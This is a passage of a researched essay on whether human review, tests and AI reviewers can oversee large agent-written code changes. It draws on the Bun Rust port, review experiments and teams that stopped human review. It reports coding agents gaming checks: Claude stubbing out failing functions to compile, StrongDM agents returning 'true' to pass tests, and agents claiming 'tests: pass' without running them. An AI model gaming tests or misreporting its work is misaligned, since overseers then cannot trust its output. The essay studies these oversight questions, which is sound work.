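Even these totals are probably too low, because they are based on the old program's 535,496 lines. The pull request for the new one added more than a million lines, which would take over 2,000 hours to review at 500 lines an hour.

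The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed speed. One person would have to read about 6,100 lines an hour to get through just the original number of lines in 11 eight-hour days. That is almost the same pace as the payments reviewer with six minutes for 600 lines. A team of 12 or 13 could do it at 500 lines an hour if they did nothing else, but each person would know only a small part of the program.

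Sumner did not try to have people read it all. He relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, a different language from either version of the program, so they could test the new version as they had tested the old one. He kept working until the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that the project used for testing.

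For each instance of Claude that wrote code, at least two others reviewed it for faults, seeing the proposed change but not the writer's reasoning. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* also reports two such reviews before each commit. In one case that Sumner published, the new code had compiled without errors and looked plausible, but a reviewer found that it would release a piece of memory that another component was still using, and that this component would then release it a second time.

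Sumner himself focused mainly on the process. Before the translation began, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to carry Bun's patterns over into Rust, and he read the resulting guide himself. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he monitored the agents and read their output for problems. Told to make the code compile, Claude replaced the failing functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner then changed the instructions instead of repairing each function by hand.

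This was real oversight, but of a different kind from line-by-line review. Sumner had written the first version of Bun, knew what the finished program was supposed to do, and could stop the port at any time. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, he came close to being an owner of the whole batch, one of the alternatives they propose to individual approvals. He could answer for the decision to merge and the method behind it, though he could not have vouched for each of a million lines from having read them.

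According to Sumner, Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June 2026 and "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing evidence that it contained the new version. A month of uneventful use by many developers is a good sign, but it is weaker evidence that the code is free of rare faults and security holes, which can take much longer to surface.

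The port was unusually easy to check without reading the code, because it was meant to behave just like the old program and any difference between the two meant something was wrong. The payments agent was adding a new rule, so there was no earlier version to show that a customer who buys two coffees should pay for both.

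## What reviewers understand of the code they approve

Giving the payments reviewer a free afternoon instead of six minutes would help only if she could find the fault by reading the code. Experiments in which people judge AI-written code suggest she might well miss it anyway and feel just as confident as if she had found it.

### What reviewers caught before coding agents

In Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study, 14% of review comments concerned defects. This percentage is a weak measure of how well reviewers found faults. The researchers took the comments from 200 discussions with at least two comments each, so their sample leaves out remarks that nobody answered. A count of comments also cannot show how many faults reviewers missed. To measure that, researchers need code whose faults they already know.

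Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the change and its context is the key to any review. They also describe two earlier studies of what developers need to know. LaToza and colleagues found that many of developers' problems came from not knowing the reasons behind a change. Sutherland and Venolia found that review discussions at Microsoft were mainly about why the author had chosen a particular design.

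Suppose a colleague had written the payments change, and the reviewer asked him why the rule used ten minutes. He might explain that the shops' systems keep resending a failed request for about that long. She could then ask how the code distinguishes a resent request from a second purchase, and he would realise that it treats them the same.

### Code with no author to ask

If an agent wrote the change, the reviewer can ask the developer who set the task, but that developer may never have noticed the number. She can also ask the agent, which will usually give a reason, though not necessarily the one that led to the code.

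Reviewers of AI-written code also lose a clue to whether unusual complexity has a purpose. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues interviewed 32 software practitioners after a review experiment. A game developer told them that when a person writes something strangely complex, there is probably a reason for the effort, but that the same complexity in AI-written code just looked strange.

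The developer's prompt to the AI system can partly replace the author's explanation. In the experiment, the code labelled as AI-written came with the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt in their reviews. Some treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, while others read it as documentation. But the payments agent was asked to stop customers from paying twice when a connection drops, and it did. A reviewer who compared its code with the prompt would find that they matched.

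Reviewers' experience with colleagues' mistakes may also be less useful for checking AI-written code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) summarises earlier research on bugs in such code. One study found that AI-written code shares common mistakes with human code and has flaws such as duplicated blocks and irrelevant helper functions. Another identified ten bug patterns that differ from those in human code. A developer in the study by Khojah and colleagues expected AI-written code to pass the tests but contain logic errors.

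In earlier research cited by Wu and colleagues, developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

### How often people spot a fault

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state something that should be true and raise an error if it isn't. They showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, a series of small functions, each with an assertion about its result. About half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers had to say whether each one was correct and how sure they were.

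Participants identified 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds and was no lower when they had judged wrongly.

One function returned the items that two lists have in common, each listed once. The faulty assertion kept duplicates, so it would have rejected some correct answers. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the problem, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

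Programmers who caught a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. This fits the idea that finding a fault takes extra effort, but it doesn't show that everyone would do better with more time. Kaufman and Murali also asked ten more people to think aloud while judging assertions. These people were wrong in seven of the 12 cases where they relied on intuition.

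GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and newer models may make fewer or different mistakes. The tasks were also easier than most code reviews in that each function was short and came with a description of what it should do. The payments reviewer has to judge nine files without a description that mentions a second coffee.

Summaries by the system that wrote the code may not help reviewers much. Kaufman and Murali gave some programmers a plain-language explanation of the assertion, and on average this made no significant difference to their accuracy, even when the explanation was exact. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion did were worse than exact ones. Programmers who got these incomplete explanations were significantly more confident than those who got none, but they were right 54% of the time, compared with 63%, though the researchers present this accuracy comparison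 only as anecdotal.

An agent could easily describe the payments change as "Prevents duplicate charges when a request is resent," which is accurate but leaves out how the code decides that a charge is a duplicate.

Security faults are even harder to spot, because the fault is often something missing from the code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on 14 observed sessions in which developers worked with AI assistants. In two of them, the developer caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. One saw at once that the AI-written code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were any more security concerns. In the other 12 sessions, the developers either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. These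 developers were building software rather than reviewing a colleague's change, and 14 sessions are too few to give a reliable rate.

People can be just as overconfident about code they write themselves. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants completed two security tasks, with or without an AI assistant. None of their solutions was fully secure, but most participants expressed confidence in them. The assistant had no significant effect on that confidence, but Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe it was secure.

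### Whether a label makes people read more closely

Reviewers might compensate by reading more carefully when they know that an AI system wrote the code. Khojah and colleagues tested this by tracking the eyes of their 32 participants as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without, so the quality of the code could not explain any difference in how they read it.

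The label made participants look at the code for longer, by about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage. But the distance their eyes jumped between resting points did not change. Short jumps usually mean line-by-line reading, while long ones suggest skimming. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly, even though many said in interviews that they had.

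That conclusion may be a little harsh. People who pause longer on the same lines could be thinking harder about them, and the researchers cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The experiment can't settle this because the researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found.

The label also changed what 12 of the 32 people looked for. Those who trusted AI systems more expected the logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted them less checked the logic. A trusting reviewer might therefore tidy up the names in the payments change without checking the ten-minute rule.

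### Five defects in a hundred changes

How many faults a review process lets through depends on these detection rates, but also on how many faulty changes there are and how readily the reviewer objects.

Signal detection theory is a way to analyse a reviewer's decision to approve or stop a change. A hit is a faulty change that she stops, and a false alarm is a sound change that she stops. The theory separates how well she can tell faulty changes from sound ones (her sensitivity) and how much evidence of a fault she needs before she objects (her criterion).

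Suppose the payments reviewer receives 100 changes, five of them defective, and performs like the programmers Kaufman and Murali tested. She would catch 49% of the defective changes and wrongly reject about 26% of the correct ones, the same share of correct assertions that those programmers rejected.

On average, she stops 0.49 × 5 = 2.45 of the defective changes and approves the other 2.55. She also stops 0.26 × 95 = 24.7 sound changes, so only about one in 11 of her objections is justified. Of the changes she approves, 3.5% are defective, compared with 5% of all the changes she reviews.

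Now suppose the code improves and only one change in 100 is defective. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) compared AI-written and human-written solutions to programming exercises and found that AI-written code can have fewer bugs, though exercises are much simpler than changes to a payments system. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, for every 100 changes the reviewer approves half a defective one on average but still stops nearly 26 sound ones, so only about one in 54 of her objections is justified.

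Her colleagues would soon complain about that, and she would learn to change her criterion and object only when she was sure.

A reviewer's sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A hit rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26% give a d′ of about 0.62. A reviewer who could not tell good code from bad would score zero, and one with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would score about 2.6. If the payments reviewer's sensitivity stays at 0.62 but she expects no faults and objects to only 5% of sound changes, her hit rate falls to 15%.

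| Reviewer | Defective changes per 100 | Defective and stopped | Defective and approved | Sound but stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects readily (49% hits, 26% false alarms) | 5 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 24.7 |
| Objects readily | 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 25.7 |
| Expects no faults (15% hits, 5% false alarms) | 5 | 0.75 | 4.25 | 4.8 |
| Expects no faults | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 5.0 |

Better code can outweigh worse reviewing. A reviewer who expects no faults and receives one defective change lets through fewer defects than a reviewer who objects readily and receives five. The software is safer, although her approval contributes little to that. This holds only if the number of changes stays the same. If agents cut the defect rate from 5% to 2% but triple the number of changes from 100 to 300, she receives six defective changes. If she catches 15% of them, she approves about five, twice as many as the reviewer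 who objected readily.

### What happens when faults are rare

The shift in criterion is well established among people who search images for targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change consistently. The researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

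These results may not carry over to code, because looking for a knife in an X-ray image is very different from working out what a payment rule does. The effect may also be smaller among code reviewers. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, whereas a code reviewer may wait weeks to find out or never find out at all. The smaller studies in their analysis also tended to report the most extreme shifts, which can be a sign that researchers published striking results more often than dull ones.

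The experiment by Kaufman and Murali probably overstates how well reviewers catch faults. About half of its assertions were wrong, so the programmers would soon have learned to expect faults. A reviewer who rarely sees faulty changes has less reason to look for them, and could well catch fewer than 49% of them.

A reviewer may also stop looking sooner. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long it makes sense to check AI-written work. If a fault is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find it. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above κ/(c − R), where R is the time to fix a fault found during checking and c is the time to deal with one that gets through.

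In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, R is ten and c is 600, so checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.85% of the work is faulty. For the 100 changes with five defects, the model gives nearly nine minutes of checking per change, enough to find 83% of the defects. A reviewer who believes that only one change in 100 is defective would spend less than a minute on each and find 15% of the defects. If she believes that only one in 200 is defective, she wouldn't check at all, and all five defects would get through.

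The payments reviewer would probably need more than five minutes on average to find a fault in 600 lines, so the exact times matter less than how strongly they depend on the error rate she expects. The model predicts that reviewers who underestimate the error rate work faster and let more faults through. Lijo, an independent researcher, tested this prediction on an AI reviewer that checked business briefs containing nine figures each. The AI let no wrong figures through when it was told the true error rate. When it was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. The test supports the model's reasoning more than it predicts how people behave, because an AI system given explicit costs is a poor substitute for a tired engineer.

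### Losing the skill to review

Sensitivity can also change, because it depends partly on skill. Developers have traditionally learned to read code largely by writing and repairing it. Bainbridge, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder for people to oversee, partly because their skills fade.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether using AI affects how well developers learn. According to InfoQ (2026), the researchers recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for a year or more. All had to learn Trio, a programming library none of them knew. The researchers randomly assigned them to complete two coding tasks with or without AI, then quizzed everyone.

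Those who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, an unofficial summary. The gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group's average was about a quarter lower, though news reports often describe it as "17% lower". The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin report that AI use impaired conceptual understanding, debugging and the ability to read code, which are the skills a reviewer needs. The Decoder suggests one reason is that the group without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand the library.

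How developers used the AI seems to have greatly affected their scores. InfoQ reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the researchers did not assign developers to these ways of working, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

The trial measured what people learned about a new library shortly after using it. It did not show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have, or that lower quiz scores lead to missed faults in review. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, neither years of experience nor knowledge of Python predicted how well people judged the assertions, but these were short, self-contained puzzles. An engineer who has spent years on payment systems may be no better at them than a newcomer, yet is far more likely to consider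 what happens when a customer buys the same thing twice.

That kind of knowledge is at risk when people stop reading code altogether. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and they have no idea why. These are anecdotes from people at companies that use agents unusually heavily. But both describe people who no longer know their own systems well, which would make it hard for them to judge the next change.

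### How much a reviewer needs to understand

Some developers would object that this sets the wrong standard. Programmers don't read the machine code their compilers produce, yet they answer for the result. On this view, a reviewer needs to understand what a change is for, what could go wrong and how it connects to the rest of the system, but can leave the individual lines to tests and tools.

The comparison with compilers is only partly right. A compiler translates what the programmer has written, whereas an agent also has to decide things that nobody specified. Nobody told the payments agent how to recognise a duplicate, so it chose a ten-minute window itself. The reviewer could skip most of the 600 lines without much danger, but she needs to know about that decision.

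The payments fault is a good argument for reviewing intent. Anyone who has worked in a café would object to the ten-minute rule just from hearing it described, but an engineer who read all nine files focusing on syntax could easily miss the problem.

Some experienced users of agents already divide the work in this way. Ververs and colleagues studied the writings of four respected engineers who adopted coding agents early, in 2025. All four set out the purpose, constraints and success criteria before handing over any work, and they kept decisions about architecture, technology and boundaries for themselves. But the researchers chose these engineers partly because they had produced high-quality software, so their example shows that the approach can work for very capable people, not how often it fails for others.

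People also seem to notice things at this level that current AI reviewers don't. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared three AI reviewers with 1,912 concerns that people had raised about agent instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. The AI reviewers raised about 5% to 7% of the human concerns about things a reviewer can verify, such as outdated facts. The best of them raised 2.2% of the concerns that depended most on judgement. However, instruction files are mostly prose rather than code, and the study measured the AI reviewers against the human concerns, so it could not count what people had missed. The study supports giving people the questions of judgement, but it doesn't support the idea that they can answer those questions about code they haven't read.

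The experiment by Kaufman and Murali is again the most direct test of how well people review intent. Other researchers had proposed that developers check AI-written assertions about what a program should do instead of reading the whole program. The experiment counts against that proposal, because people detected only 49% of the wrong assertions, even though an assertion is a short statement of intended behaviour.

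The results varied widely between functions, however. People did best when they could match each part of the assertion to a part of the written description. For one function whose description set out separate conditions, they caught 75% of the wrong assertions and accepted 82% of the correct ones. Reviewing intent may therefore work better if people can compare the rules with what they wanted, one condition at a time. None of these studies compares reviewers who work this way with reviewers who read every line, so it is still unclear which group would miss fewer faults.

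The payments company would also need a reliable way to extract the rules. If the agent writes the list and leaves out the ten-minute rule, the reviewer will approve an incomplete account of the change. A person or a tool has to check the list against the code, and a person doing this must read at least the parts where the agent made decisions.

Bodkin and colleagues set a standard between these positions for AI research teams. They would require the team collectively to have a deep understanding of a project's architecture and design, its process, and how the implementation behaves, but only good familiarity with its findings and their analysis. Their standard doesn't require anyone to have read every line, but someone who knew only the purpose of the payments change would fail it, because the ten-minute rule is part of how the implementation behaves.

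How closely to check a change can also depend on how long a fault would take to deal with. In Lijo's model, if a fault that gets through review takes only an hour to deal with, checking is worthwhile only when more than 10% of the work is faulty. If 5% is faulty, a reviewer would then be right to approve a change to a button's colour without checking it. A fault that misses payments at a chain of cafés might take 100 hours to deal with. In that case, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, and under the model a reviewer should spend about 20 minutes checking each change.

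A team that wants to stop checking such changes would first need good evidence that its agents' error rate is below that threshold. By the formula Lijo uses, 95% confidence would require nearly 3,600 carefully checked changes in a row without a fault. The checks would also have to catch the faults, so a reviewer who misses half of them could not provide that evidence.

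## Tests and AI reviewers that stand in for human review

Fatigue doesn't affect tests, and an AI reviewer can get through 600 lines in minutes. If together they caught what a careful colleague would catch, the payments company would no longer need to rely on a reviewer with six minutes to spare. Whether they do depends on what they check and whether they miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code.

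### What a passing test establishes

None of the automated checks that the payments change passed was wrong, but none of them covered the second coffee.

Romanchuk and Bondar make the general point that CI checks code only against conditions someone has written down. It can establish that the syntax is valid, the program builds, the code follows style rules and the existing tests pass, but not that those tests are sufficient, the design is sound or the change does what somebody wanted.

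If an agent writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes agents at the software company StrongDM taking shortcuts such as writing code that just returned "true", which is enough to pass a narrowly written test. Some tools may not confirm that the tests ran. Romanchuk and Bondar give a simplified example of a program that searches an agent's report for the words "tests: pass", which the agent could write whether or not it had run the tests.

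Maintainers may reject many AI-written patches that pass tests, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests of a widely used benchmark. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

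Some of these rejections concerned style or project conventions. In others, the maintainer said that the patch didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests had not revealed. But human approval is a noisy standard too, since the maintainers approved only 68% of the patches that their own projects had once accepted.

The study probably understates what agents can do now. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had one attempt with no feedback. The maintainers also worked without their usual CI results. But the tasks were small. The human fixes averaged about 17 changed lines, and a 600-line change can contain far more faults that no test covers.

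### Whether more checks mean less reading

After a failure, firms often add another automated check. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can make human review worse, even if the new check works perfectly.

The argument starts from a reviewer with a fixed amount of time. She can read a passing check in a second, but the code behind it might take her an hour. As the number of checks grows, she relies on them more and reads the code less often. Over time, her team comes to expect approval whenever every check passes, and reading the code stops being a normal part of the job. She then becomes less familiar with the code, so H, the rate at which she can properly verify changes, falls. Adding checks would therefore bring the responsibility vacuum closer.

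The premise that the marks replace reading is doubtful, even if marks are quicker to read than code and many reviewers are short of time. Checks can also save a reviewer time. A failed test can send a change back to the agent before she has opened it, and an automatic formatter can spare her from commenting on spacing. Whether she spends that time on the logic depends on her employer, and Romanchuk and Bondar simply assume an organisation that prefers throughput to careful verification.

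A firm could test the argument by planting a fault that no check covers, then showing some reviewers a long list of passing checks and others only a note that the change is ready. If the argument is right, reviewers who see the list will spend less time on the code and miss the fault more often. The firm could test the slower effect on H by adding new checks for one team at a time.

Research on rare targets gives a separate reason to expect the same result, because good checks leave fewer faults for the reviewer to find. This could happen even if she had plenty of time.

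The closest experiment used AI-written reviews instead of green marks. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted issues, such as logic bugs and documentation that didn't match the code. The developers worked unaided in a third of the reviews and started from a GPT-4 review in another third. In the rest, the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted issue and presented it as AI output.

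Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues whether or not they had GPT-4's review. That review listed 42% of the issues on average, so developers who had it added very little. They kept 89% of what it reported and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. In total, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers who worked unaided. They reported more minor issues than the unaided developers, but did not report a greater number of serious ones.

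However, they spent about as long on the task. The developers looked in different places but kept reading, which counts against the simplest version of Romanchuk and Bondar's argument. With 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on how many faults people found. It is also weak evidence about green marks, which may affect reading more, since a list of problems gives a reviewer something to look up in the code.

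A newer, better model than GPT-4 might not change this behaviour. Developers who received the complete list kept almost all of it but saved no time, because they had to check each comment against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own, which a firm could try at almost no cost.

### What AI reviewers find

AI reviewers have spread quickly. At the company that set out to double its output, they were reviewing 84% of pull requests by the end. Estimates of how good they are vary a lot depending on who tests them and on what.

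*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 samples of code. It scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a reviewer finds most of the faults and raises few false alarms. The score was 0.847 on artificial examples but only 0.066 on real pull requests. Scores were also 15 times as high on small changes as on large ones, so the models would probably do poorly on a 600-line change.

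A score this low on real code is partly a measurement problem. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real pull request, so an AI reviewer can be marked down for finding a real fault that isn't listed. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) avoided this by having people judge the extra findings. ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests on which human reviewers had suggested improvements. It raised only 10% of their points, but about 40% of the many other points it raised were meaningful. ChatGPT would have been a poor replacement for those reviewers, but useful alongside them if someone was willing to read through the roughly 60% of its extra points that weren't meaningful.

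Developers act on AI review comments much less often than on human ones. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes suggested by human reviewers and 16.6% of those suggested by AI reviewers. Code size and complexity grew more after developers adopted AI suggestions than after they adopted human ones. Earlier work cited in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) found that 60% to 70% of AI comments went unresolved.

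Because developers act on few of the AI reviewers' comments, a firm cannot judge how much these reviewers improve the code by counting the pull requests they comment on. The ignored comments weren't necessarily wrong. Some may be correct but trivial, and a developer can ignore a bot more comfortably than a colleague who will ask about it.

The content of the comments differed too. Over 95% of the AI comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements, whereas people also asked questions to understand the change. Of the conversations that AI reviewers started, 85% to 87% ended after the first comment, so there was usually little discussion when no person started one.

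### Why an AI reviewer may repeat the author's mistake

A second check is most useful if it misses different faults from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss half of all faults. If their misses are independent, 25% of faults (0.5 × 0.5) will get past both, but this rises to 50% if they miss the same faults, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. More generally, if each misses a share m of faults and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is m² + ρm(1 − m). If m and ρ are both 0.5, that is 37.5%.

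The agent that wrote the code has often checked it already, so the faults that reach a reviewer are mostly ones the agent missed. A reviewer based on the same model has the same training and may have the same gaps, so it is likely to miss those faults too. A second copy of the payments agent's model might also accept the ten-minute rule, and approve both the code and the tests.

Monperrus, who wants agents to replace most human review, acknowledges this risk and proposes requiring several agents, perhaps based on different models, to agree before a change proceeds. In the open-source projects that Zhong, Noei and colleagues studied, agents rarely reviewed agent-written code. When they did, the agent was reviewing its own work in 94% of the conversations.

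Models vary widely in how well they catch their own mistakes. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) had models modernise old code and then judge whether the new version still behaved the same way. The behaviour had changed in 262 cases, and the models wrongly approved 83 of them (31.7%). Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. Models that made more errors were not necessarily worse at catching them, so a firm cannot assume that an agent that writes good code will review it well.

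*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by another company's model on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite the program but not run it. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
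| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Having a model review its own code can still help a good deal. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed programs and broke six that had worked. Using a different model as the reviewer can do harm, as when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, repairing three and breaking 13. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) calls this kind of behaviour overcorrection. A reviewer that differs from the model that wrote the code also has to be good at reviewing, and in this experiment Claude working alone did at least as well as any pair.

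Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tried to measure how often different models miss the same errors. The test used 30 Korean programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. Two separate Claude reviews together found 64 of the errors, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85.

Much of the mixed pair's gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from using different models. The single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair.

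The mixed pair also did worse than two independent reviewers would have. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, so if their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 together. Either the two models share some blind spots or some errors are hard for any model to find. Song is cautious about these results, partly because the program that matched findings to planted errors may have made mistakes that nobody checked. But the results fit a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which Song summarises. When two models both got a question wrong on one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger, more accurate models made more similar errors.

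Adding more agents may not help much. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. This was a false alarm rather than a missed fault, but a firm that required its agents to agree would have made the same mistake with the same confidence.

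### Teams that stopped reviewing each change

The practical test worked because its result didn't depend on what any of the agents believed. The best argument for ending human review of every change builds on the same idea. People find few faults by reading code, and an hour of reading improves only one change, whereas a good test written in that time helps check every later change. A firm with limited staff time might therefore do better to spend it on tests.

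It isn't clear how many teams have acted on this. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, and that agents alone had reviewed most of the rest. But in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. They caution that such trends can reverse with reasonable changes in method, such as whether to count the developer who prompted the agent as a reviewer.

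Among publicly known examples, StrongDM has gone furthest in replacing human review. In July 2025, three of its engineers started a team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. After agents took shortcuts on ordinary tests, the team began writing what McCarthy, one of the three, calls scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. The team often stores them outside the codebase, where the agents writing the code cannot adapt to them. An AI judge then estimates the share of runs that would have satisfied the user.

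The team had agents build working imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Google Drive, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. An agent could build the same mistake about how Slack behaves into both the product and the imitation. The team partly guarded against this by requiring the imitations to work with popular, publicly available software written for the real services.

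Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking*, reports seeing working demonstrations when he visited the team in October 2025. He was struck that the product managed users' access permissions, because security software is the last thing he would have expected a team to build from unreviewed AI-written code. He also questioned the cost, since McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI.

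OpenAI ran a larger experiment, which Lopopolo (2026) describes in *Harness engineering*. The team began with three engineers and grew to seven. In five months, its agents wrote about a million lines of code and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People may review a change but don't have to. Agents review nearly everything and revise the code until all the agent reviewers approve it. The agents also start the application, operate it through a browser and read its logs. Automated rules stop them from connecting parts of the program that should stay separate.

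The team lets most changes merge with few checks that can block them, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible in a team that produces code slowly. But whether the approach is reasonable also depends on how much harm a fault does before anyone corrects it. The OpenAI product was a test version with hundreds of internal users, who could presumably put up with a broken feature for an afternoon, whereas the cafés would have lost three weeks of payments.

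The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they automated most of that work, and Lopopolo says they don't know whether the program's design will stay coherent over several years. Evidence of safety may not have been why they stopped reviewing code. According to a podcast summary by Tessl, a company that sells tools for checking agent-written code, Lopopolo said the team came to trust the code's quality out of necessity, when pull requests began to arrive faster than it could review them.

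Both teams' handling of responsibility resembles an option that Romanchuk and Bondar describe, in which a firm lets automated systems decide what to release and accepts liability for the results. Romanchuk and Bondar think a firm that does this openly admits to the responsibility vacuum but doesn't fill it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* makes a similar criticism of StrongDM, where no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it or built the imitation service it ran against.

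StrongDM says its engineers still define what a system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. If the payments company tested a scenario in which a customer buys two identical coffees five minutes apart, the test would catch the faulty ten-minute rule every time, whereas a tired reviewer might miss it. But someone would first have to think of that scenario, which takes the same knowledge of cafés as spotting the fault in review.

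Neither OpenAI's account nor StrongDM's gives a defect rate, an incident count or a comparison with a similar team that kept human review. Both companies also have products to sell, and OpenAI's is the coding agent itself. Willison saw StrongDM's demonstrations, which show that the software can work but not how often it fails. An outside engineer could start to find out by reading a random sample of merged changes and counting the faults that the agents, tests and scenarios missed.

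## Whether a reviewer can refuse, and whether more signatories help

Suppose the payments reviewer does notice the ten-minute rule. It is Thursday afternoon, and her team has promised a large customer the double-charge fix by Friday. She clicks "request changes", and the company's settings block the merge. She has used her formal right to refuse, but her practical power depends on whether the rule stays out of the live system.

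The developer may correct the rule, or he may find another colleague to approve the change. A manager with administrator rights may dismiss the reviewer's objection and merge the change. Or the team lead may remind the reviewer about Friday, and she may approve the change after all. In that last case the record shows an ordinary approval, so a firm that counts only overruled refusals will overestimate how free its reviewers are to refuse.

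### What a refusal costs

Refusing isn't always the right decision, even when a change has a fault. Suppose duplicate charges cost the payments company $2,000 a day and a better rule would take three days to write, so refusing costs $6,000. The reviewer thinks the ten-minute rule has a 20% chance of losing $50,000 in genuine payments before anyone notices. The expected loss is $10,000, so the company should wait. If she thought the chance was 10%, the expected loss would be $5,000, and the company would do slightly better to release the change and repair it afterwards.

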